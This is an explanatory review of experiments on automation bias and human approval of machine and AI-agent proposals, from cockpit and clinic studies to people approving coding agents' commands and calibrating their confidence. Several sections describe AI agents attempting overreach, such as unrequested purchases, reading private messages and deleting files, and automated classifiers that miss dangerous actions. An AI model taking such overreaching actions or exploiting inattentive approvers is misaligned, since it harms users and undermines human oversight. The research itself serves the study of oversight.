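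One of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed so that the computer would suggest a poor route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together, although a western route was safer. Four of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion at the start chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route and one of the ten who sketched their own.

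*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, another account of the experiment, says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. But the comparison is between four pilots and one, and if the design made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's suggestion at the start still worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of the sketching group. Several then rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They chose the computer's route instead, without considering how uncertain that part of the forecast was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

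An easier case, a flight from Portland, suggests why sketching helped. To draw a route leg by leg, pilots had to zoom in where the next leg ran close to a storm, and they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten sketching pilots chose a route farther from the storm than the computer's. Of the 20 pilots who could get a computer route, 18 took it, mostly after viewing it on the national map. Both routes were acceptable in this case, and the difference between the groups was unlikely to be due to chance.

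Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label. They argue that a ready-made proposal removes the steps in which a person would have come across the problem. This differs from skipping a check, and approvers may not notice it because they have looked at the data and compared alternatives.

Working without suggestions also had drawbacks. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm and into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than the northern route. Three sketching pilots never looked at the winds. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with computer help took the northern route. In the San Antonio case, one sketching pilot flew around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have.

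*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, which adds 27 airline dispatchers to the 30 pilots, also reports that an early suggestion changes how people assess a situation and its alternatives. Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to choose between routes instead of approving one. They warned that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one.

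### Approval compared with other degrees of automation

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether people who accept bad proposals from a machine that acts on their approval would do better with one that only advised them. In Berlin, they trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft and to find the cause when it failed. Fourteen students worked without help. The others had one of three aids. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions needed, and the third carried out those actions itself if the student confirmed its diagnosis and plan.

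Each aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the nineteenth wrong. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. Students checked by clicking on the relevant readings, which appeared for ten seconds each. They also had two smaller tasks to do.

| What the aid did | Average time to correct diagnosis | Average time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
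|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and listed actions | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and acted on approval | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

While the aids were right, every group with an aid diagnosed nearly all faults correctly at the first attempt, compared with 91% for the students without one. The approval group was the fastest. On the nineteenth fault, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got that fault wrong. Because the aids were assigned at random and everyone faced the same fault, this is good evidence that the wrong advice caused most of the errors.

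The differences between the three aids are too small to show which was safest, since one student more or less changes a group's figure by seven percentage points. The experiment does suggest that having a person carry out the action instead of the machine won't by itself protect people from a wrong diagnosis, because all three groups saw the same diagnosis and were vulnerable to it.

The approval group did check less when checking was laborious. For the most complex faults, a full check meant trying out a control action as well as taking readings, and these students tended to skip the control action. They also accepted a correct diagnosis faster than the other groups, who saw the same one. People at the approval level have a reason to agree quickly, because the repair starts as soon as they do. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others in which the machine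 acted after a fixed wait unless the person vetoed it. Participants spent longer checking than people whose aid only gave advice. They gained nothing by answering quickly, so the fixed wait, rather than the veto, may explain the difference.

Other experiments have found that more automation does more harm when it fails. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. Some had an aid that identified where the ice was, and others had one that also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but wrong information did harm, especially when it came with a recommendation.

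*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments of this kind. With more automation, people performed better in routine work and, less consistently, had a lower workload. But they performed worse when the automation failed, and they understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely to appear when a machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. Machines that recommend an action or ask for approval already select one. The results therefore favour aids that help a person understand the situation over aids that propose what to do, at least where failures have serious consequences.

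The Berlin experiment is also relevant to Bainbridge's worry about fading skills. When all the students went back to working without help, those who had used the approval aid were slightly worse than at the start at stabilising the system by hand, a task the aid had done for them. The students who had carried out the actions themselves had improved. But the approval group was no worse at diagnosing faults, the skill they needed to judge the aid's proposals. These results cover only a few hours.

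### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to refute it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Students who caught the error slowed down markedly when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students and only the approval aid, to find out what people take in from the readings they check. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not made all the necessary checks. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report the readings. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was far too low.

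Only one of the 11 knew of all the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and it was the rarest kind of error here. Most people who approved the wrong diagnosis had either not looked or not taken in what they saw. A record of which evidence an approver opened therefore doesn't show that they considered it.

The students gave the three false reports after they had accepted the diagnosis, so they may instead have seen the low flow and then misremembered it to fit their decision, much as Mosier's pilots remembered signs of a fire. But the timing data from the first experiment favour inattention, since a student who had noticed the contradiction would probably have paused over it.

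The second experiment also tested learned carelessness, the theory that each success makes people check less. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The theory predicts the opposite, though 20 correct diagnoses in an afternoon may be too few to make anyone careless. Seeing the aid fail once made much more difference. Two of the 44 students who had seen a failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not, a result that matters for the training trials discussed later.

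### Pathologists and tumour cells

Doctors have more expertise than students and more reason to trust their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 specialists, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The specialists first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

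Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share of tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing requires a share of at least 25%. The 38 cases of automation bias, in which a specialist gave up a correct estimate for wrong advice, make up about 7% of the 560 aided estimates. An earlier review of other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the specialist had been wrong to begin with, so it understates the chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. If, for example, the specialist was right and the AI wrong in 112 of the 560 cases, that chance would be 38 in 112, or 34%.

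The experiment separately measured anchoring, defined as how much the AI's estimate influenced the specialist's final estimate. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the specialist's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%.

That example crosses the 25% line. If the true figure is 20%, it counts as automation bias, even though the specialist has only averaged their own estimate with the AI's. The two measures therefore overlap, and some of the 38 cases may be ordinary averaging that happened to cross the line. Averaging is also often sensible. With the AI, the specialists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

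The study also had no control group that did both rounds without the AI. Specialists who estimate the same image twice will give somewhat different answers, and some would cross the 25% line unaided. A control group would have shown how many of the 38 reversals to expect without the AI.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that haste makes automation bias more severe. But with so few cases and such scattered errors, chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. There is stronger evidence that specialists moved further towards the AI's figure under time pressure. This was not necessarily a mistake, since their unaided estimates were also worse when they had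 to hurry.

Specialists relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. Rosbach and colleagues note that such people may also ignore good advice. With the AI, average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. Accuracy also improved, so the rise alone doesn't amount to overconfidence.

### Faults that are rarer and cost more

Random assignment lets these experiments show that an aid caused an error, which records from real workplaces rarely can. But the conditions differ from ordinary approval work in ways that affect error rates. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their students used the aid only for hours, while habits of reliance develop over months or years.

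Faults were also far more common than they would be with a good machine. Olson and Sarter put a conflict in every descent, Layton put a fault in one of four cases, and the first Berlin aid was wrong in one of 19 diagnoses. Researchers have little choice, because if one proposal in a thousand were bad, each participant would have to judge about 20,000 proposals to see 20 bad ones.

According to signal detection theory, the approver in the previous section's example would, under the best policy, accept about 80% of bad proposals when one proposal in a thousand is bad, but only about 12% when one in 19 is. An experiment in which bad proposals are common could therefore make approvers look much safer than they would be on the job.

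Higher stakes, by contrast, are a reason to approve fewer proposals. The Berlin students received €70 for taking part, and a wrong approval endangered nobody. If an unsafe approval costs $50,000 instead of $500, the same approver following the best policy accepts only about 7% of bad proposals, even when just one in a thousand is bad. The acceptance rates from these experiments could be too low or too high for a given workplace, depending on how rare its faults are and how much damage they do.

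## Experiments in which people approve the actions of AI agents

The cockpit and clinic experiments made faults frequent so that each of a few dozen participants would encounter some. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with rare faults and enough participants to compensate. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

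Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two combinations follow from the totals:

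| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

On these figures, a person would add little as a second check. If the testers had reviewed only what auto mode allowed, they would have caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, a gap too large to put down to chance. The commands that auto mode missed were evidently harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

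### Would the testers have been more careful at work?

The testers had little reason to refuse anything. A destructive command could not have affected their own projects, and questioning it might have delayed the task they were paid to do. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much these incentives could matter. Suppose an approver has a d′ of 2 and one prompt in 50 is dangerous. If an unsafe approval costs $500 and a wrongful refusal costs $20, an approver following the best policy would accept about 25% of dangerous commands. For that share to reach 86%, a wrongful refusal would have to cost about 1.4 times as much as an unsafe approval. That ratio would be absurd on a company's servers, but it may fairly describe a paid tester's position in a disposable environment.

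Other features of the design should have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, and the swapped command may not have matched what the agent was doing, which could have alerted anyone following the work.

The testers' background also matters, because a software tester who rarely uses a command line might read a dangerous command carefully and still not recognise that it is dangerous. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog.

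Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether they couldn't recognise danger or rarely refused anything. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, their d′ was zero and their refusals were no better than random. If they refused 3%, the share of all prompts that users reject in ordinary work, their d′ was about 0.8. If they refused 0.1%, it was about 2, and they could recognise danger fairly well but refused only on very strong evidence. Training in the signs of a bad command would suit testers in the first case much better than in the last.

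### The automated check

The missing figure also matters for the classifier, since a classifier can block 89% of dangerous commands simply by blocking many commands, including harmless ones. An earlier Anthropic post suggests that auto mode doesn't do this. In a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But this was a different test, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

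The earlier post also reports a worse result for the classifier, which let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it didn't include a group of people reviewing carefully.

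Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report similar results for OpenAI's automated reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace and refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The study had no human comparison group, so it supports Anthropic's figure for the classifier but provides no evidence about the figure for people.

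### The fall over a session

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who met it after 50 or more other prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Auto mode's refusal rate didn't change with session length.

As with the GitHub reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed, the cause could be fatigue or a reasonable conclusion that bad proposals are rare. Both have the same effect on safety, but they need different remedies. Rest might restore a tired approver's attention, but it wouldn't change the belief of someone who has learned that prompts are harmless.

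It's also possible that nobody changed. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Suppose careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands at any point in a session, and hasty ones refuse 3%. If hasty testers get through more prompts, they'll make up a larger share of the people who reach the fiftieth, and the refusal rate will fall even if nobody tires. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Even with random placement, only testers whose way of working generates many prompts could see the dangerous one after the fiftieth.

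### A day with a personal assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who don't work in software and counted wrongful refusals. The 113 participants, all US residents, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the user's private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

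The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. Unlike Anthropic's auto mode, it never blocked an action itself. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind, participants chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

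| | Approved every action | AI model reviewed first | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who reviewed every action allowed 94% of the required actions. The group with an AI reviewer allowed 97%, and Yan describes the rate in the third group as high too. Participants therefore weren't blocking overreach just by refusing everything. The first group's d′, a measure of how well they distinguished overreach from required actions, was about 1.8.

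Writing rules gave 20 percentage points less protection than approving each action, after statistical adjustment, with a margin of error of 12 points. The gap between the rules group and the AI-review group was smaller and not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time. Yan assigned the first wave of participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the rules group. Among the 94 people in the first wave, the gap between writing rules and approving each action was 25 points, so the later recruits didn't create it.

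The rules protected people so little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an overreach action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the group that set rules, participants approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically.

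The 67% partly reflects who received the prompts, since participants who had chosen "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it. But the overall blocking rate of 40% includes everything that "never" rules stopped, so this difference in who was prompted can't explain why the group did worse overall. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's data can't establish that.

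Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants what an assistant should be allowed to do. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned a kind of overreach that the person answering had earlier said should never happen, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds on seeing the particular case, or found it harder to refuse a specific, helpful-sounding request than to disapprove of such requests in general. People in the rules group nevertheless felt as much in control as the other participants.

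Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them probably thought it was a good idea. Without that action, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so approving them is easier to call an error.

### Watching an agent and checking its plan

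People can oversee an agent without answering a prompt for every action. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment on dark patterns, which are website designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend. The 22 participants, who didn't know what the study was about, did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Letting a recording play counted as approval and skipping it counted as refusal, so their oversight was closer to the veto level than the approval level.

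Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. Otherwise they tended to accept what it did unless something unexpected happened. On ten of the 16 tasks, they avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone, and on four they avoided it equally often. But they noticed fewer manipulations when overseeing it, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. Operator was good at avoiding some of the manipulative designs by itself, so the better results don't mean that people were good overseers. Each figure comes from about a dozen people at most.

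*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested whether people can recognise a flawed plan before an agent carries it out. In the study, 248 people used an agent built on an older model for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights or exchanging currency. Three of the six plans contained flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the sound ones, so as a group they showed no ability to tell the two apart.

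Some of the flaws were minor, and one flawed plan still led to the right result about three-quarters of the time. But the plan for exchanging currency never worked when the agent carried it out without help, and about 84% of these participants trusted it.

Letting people intervene while the agent worked made little difference to accuracy on average. The agent reached the right result 53% of the time when users could approve or change each action, and 54% of the time when it ran automatically. Users improved the results on a travel-planning task but made them slightly worse on an alarm-setting task, where the original plan was correct.

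### A game with many threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 plays and about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats.

The large number of decisions makes the averages precise, but this is weak evidence about approvers at work. The players chose to take part, many probably after seeing the game on a technology forum. They knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Wauters points out that threats are rare in everyday work. Another limitation is that Wauters is the only author.

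The game is more useful for comparing commands with each other. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands to access data outside the task. Three commands looked routine in the prompt, but the activity log just above it showed that they were dangerous. Players missed these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats of the same broad type. Time pressure may have contributed, since reading the log took time players could have spent scoring points.

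About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one harmless settings change 59% of the time, and 45% of players refused to let the agent delete old build files. Seven percent of players approved every command.

Misses fell over the first few commands and rose again near the end of a game. The late rise resembles the decline in Anthropic's experiment, but a game lasts only about ten decisions, and players may have been rushing to finish before time ran out.

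### Do people miss more when bad proposals are rare?

Signal detection theory predicts that they will. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect and notes that researchers have documented it in visual search. The agent experiments fit it only in part:

| Experiment | Share of proposals that were bad | Bad ones accepted | Good ones refused |
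|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 86% | Not reported |
| Wauters | 34% | 34% | No overall figure |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 40% | 6% |
| *Plan-Then-Execute*, trust in uneditable plans | 50% | 87% | 13% |
| Yan, after AI review | 70% | 46% | About 11% |

Among the experiments in which people actually approved actions, the one with the rarest faults had the highest miss rate, as the prevalence effect predicts. But in *Plan-Then-Execute*, where half the plans were flawed, people trusted flawed plans just as often as people in that experiment missed faults. This shows that people can miss most faults even when faults are common, but it doesn't refute the prevalence effect, because *Plan-Then-Execute* asked about trust rather than approval and its flaws were subtler than a dangerous command.

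Yan's first two groups are easier to compare because they came from the same pool of people and judged the same seven overreach actions. For the second group, the AI reviewer removed eight harmless prompts, which raised the share of prompts that were overreach from 39% to 70%. If people with a d′ of 1.8 had adjusted fully, they would have refused about 83% of the overreach instead of 60%. The second group refused 54%, and its difference from the first group could easily be chance. Having fewer prompts didn't help either, although participants spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight.

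This doesn't rule out an effect of rarity. Nobody told the participants how often overreach would occur, and they had little chance to find out from ten prompts without feedback. Overreach was also common in both groups, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when one proposal in a thousand is bad.

The kind of bad proposal matters at least as much within these studies. In Yan's first group, at a single base rate, approval of overreach actions ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for the call to the airport. In Wauters's game, approval ranged from 12% for the obviously destructive commands to 65% for the most-missed command. Differences that large could account for much of the gap between Anthropic's testers and Wauters's players, who also differed in what they were looking for and in the consequences they faced for a mistake. Hossain and colleagues,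 whose 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, varied the design of the prompt instead. To measure the effect of rarity, an experiment would need to show similar people the same dangerous commands, randomly vary the number of harmless commands between them, and count how many harmless commands people refused.

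## Experiments that compare approvers' confidence with their accuracy

The experiments described so far mostly counted how often people accepted bad proposals. Their confidence also matters, because approvers who feel sure of a decision have no reason to look again or ask a colleague. To measure overconfidence, researchers have to ask approvers how sure they are of their decisions and compare the answers with how often those decisions were correct.

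### The Brier score

When people state their confidence as a probability, researchers can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who is 95% sure and wrong scores 0.95² = 0.9025, while someone who is 60% sure and wrong scores 0.6² = 0.36. If they had been right, they would have scored 0.0025 and 0.16. Lower scores are better, so high confidence worsens the score of a wrong decision more than it improves the score of a right one.

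Over many decisions, people get the best (lowest) average Brier score by stating what they really believe. Suppose an approver is right 70% of the time. They average about 0.27 if they always state 95% confidence, and 0.21 if they always state 70%. The difference, about 0.06, is the square of their overconfidence (0.25).

The score also rewards being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two code-reviewing agents. The first is 70% confident in every submission, while the second is 95% confident in correct submissions and 30% confident in incorrect ones. If 70% of submissions are correct, both agents' average confidence is close to that share, but the first scores 0.21 and the second about 0.03, where lower is better.

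An average score can hide poor judgment on bad proposals, where decisions matter most. The approver in the earlier example accepts everything with 99% confidence when one proposal in a hundred is bad. Their average score is 0.0099, which looks excellent, but they score 0.98 on every bad proposal. A fair test therefore has to report approvers' confidence on bad proposals separately.

In many experiments, people rate their confidence, such as 4 out of 5, instead of giving a probability. Researchers can't calculate a Brier score from these ratings, because a 4 doesn't necessarily mean 80% sure. They can still use the ratings to test whether people are more confident when they are right.

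### Three kinds of overconfidence

Someone who confidently approves a bad proposal may have made any of three mistakes, which discussions of overconfidence often merge. *Overrating the machine* means believing that its proposals are right more often than they are. *Overrating oneself* means expecting to do better at a task than one does. *Overrating the check* means overestimating how many of a proposal's faults one's inspection would catch. A skilled programmer who judges their own ability accurately can still overestimate how many faults they would find in a two-minute look at someone else's code.

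Approvers can become equally overconfident by overrating the machine or by overrating their own check. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad, and an approver's check catches half of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. A proposal that passes the check is then about 95% likely to be good. An approver who thinks only one proposal in fifty is bad will feel about 99% sure. So will an approver who knows the true error rate but thinks the check catches nine bad proposals in ten. Telling approvers how often the machine fails would correct only the first mistake.

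### Belief in the machine

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a language model's answer to a question, along with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer higher only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the right answer about 75% of the time. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

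The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overrate such models in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the two models that answered the multiple-choice questions got only 50% to 55% of them right. A participant who judged the models by their usual performance would have expected higher accuracy. The choice of questions less easily explains why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

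People can also underrate a machine. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors in ten attempts at drawing diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

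If people bid what they expected to win, those bids imply success rates of 54%, 48% and 42% after the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. They may also reflect a dislike of gambling. But the implied rate fell by only 12 points while the tool's actual rate fell by 40. People noticed the errors and adjusted too little, so they would judge a good tool more harshly, relative to its record, than a bad one.

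Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as belonging to their own military or an adversary's. After most answers, a human analyst or an AI algorithm offered an identification, and participants could switch to it. Among those advised by the AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate background, the highest rate, and 16% for those with the most.

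Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. The pattern is consistent with that, but switching isn't an error in itself, and participants never rated how sure they were. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice would be correct, so it was right only about half the time. The fall at the top of the index is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was 0.86. The experimenters didn't assign participants their level of AI knowledge, so other differences between participants could explain the pattern.

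Participants switched more often when the experimenters said the aid had "undergone extensive testing and training" than when they said it was still in testing, but for the AI the difference was under two percentage points.

They also report that people with more self-confidence relied on the AI less. They measured self-confidence by the number of aircraft a person identified correctly in five practice rounds with feedback. People with no correct answers later changed their answer on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, and people with a perfect score did so 18% of the time. But a perfect practice score is a good reason to trust one's own judgement, so the result could reflect sensible calibration just as easily as overconfidence.

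### Belief in one's own performance

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but believed they got about 17. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. A second study replicated the findings with 452 people who were paid for accurate self-assessment.

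The estimates were of how well people did when working with ChatGPT, so they don't separate overconfidence in oneself from overconfidence in ChatGPT. Someone who thinks ChatGPT almost never errs will expect a high score even if they have a modest view of their own logical ability.

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), by contrast, 704 people predicted how many of six test items they would solve, and on average they predicted too few. The group that had practised without AI underestimated by 0.9 items, and the groups that had used it underestimated by 0.5 to 0.7.

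Horowitz and Kahn measured how far people followed a machine, while Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people judged their own results. Their findings on whether knowledge of AI helps may therefore both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Someone may know that AI makes mistakes and still be too sure of having avoided them. Robin Welsch, one of Fernandes's co-authors, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems.

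Taking part in a decision can also raise confidence without improving the decision. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict, on a scale of 0 to 100, how American students had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants chose whether to receive a prediction from an algorithm or from another person. For 108 of them, that prediction counted as their answer. The other 184 could adjust it first, and did so 63% of the time.

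People who could adjust the advice were more confident in their answers than those who couldn't, but slightly less accurate. They rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41, and their average error was 18.0 points, compared with 17.4. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. A confidence of 48 isn't high, and the scale wasn't a probability, so we can't tell how overconfident either group was.

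Participants also adjusted the worst predictions less often than the others, 60% of the time compared with 64%, and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an "emergency brake". That may be too harsh, because the algorithm and the participants saw the same facts about each student. The largest errors probably came from students whose results were unusual for their profile, and a careful person would have had little reason to suspect those predictions. Approvers can catch a machine's worst errors only if they have some information that it lacked or misused.

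Participants also overrated the algorithm somewhat. They rated their confidence in its predictions at 57 and in the human advisers' predictions at 46, even though the experimenters had told them that the algorithm and the advisers were equally accurate on average.

### Confidence in checks of an agent's code

Approvers mostly need to know whether their check was good enough. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether 86 programmers knew this when judging AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6, well below the 1.8 for people who approved every action in Yan's experiment.

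One function returned the items two lists had in common. The incorrect assertion for it looked sensible but failed when a list contained the same number twice. 10% of participants spotted the problem, while 92% recognised the correct version.

Participants' average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong and whether the assertion was correct or not. If a 4 means 80% sure, they were overconfident, because they were right only about 61% of the time. Their Brier score would then be about 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying "50%" every time.

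Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required raised average confidence from 3.99, the average with no explanation, to 4.25. People who read these incomplete explanations were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for people given none, though that gap could be due to chance. The loss of accuracy was clearer when incomplete explanations were compared with complete ones.

People in that experiment judged single lines of code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people instead accepted or corrected whole functions written by a coding agent. Each person did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent fault that the tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read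 and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After each task, they rated how sure they were that the solution met every requirement.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A Brier score can't be calculated from ratings on this scale, but they were clearly not a useful warning of failure. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed faults and 4.12 for unfixed ones.

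The participants' problem was that they felt just as sure about the faulty solutions as about the good ones. They may not have been overconfident about their work as a whole, because silent faults affected only a third of the tasks. If nearly all the other solutions were right, about 80% of everything they handed in was right, and someone who felt 80% sure every time would have been well calibrated.

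Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each check failed:

| What happened with the 43 faults that participants didn't fix | Cases |
|---|---|
| They ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| They made only generic extra checks | 23 |
| They checked for a different, plausible fault | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| They recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

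One task was to calculate a member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose it.

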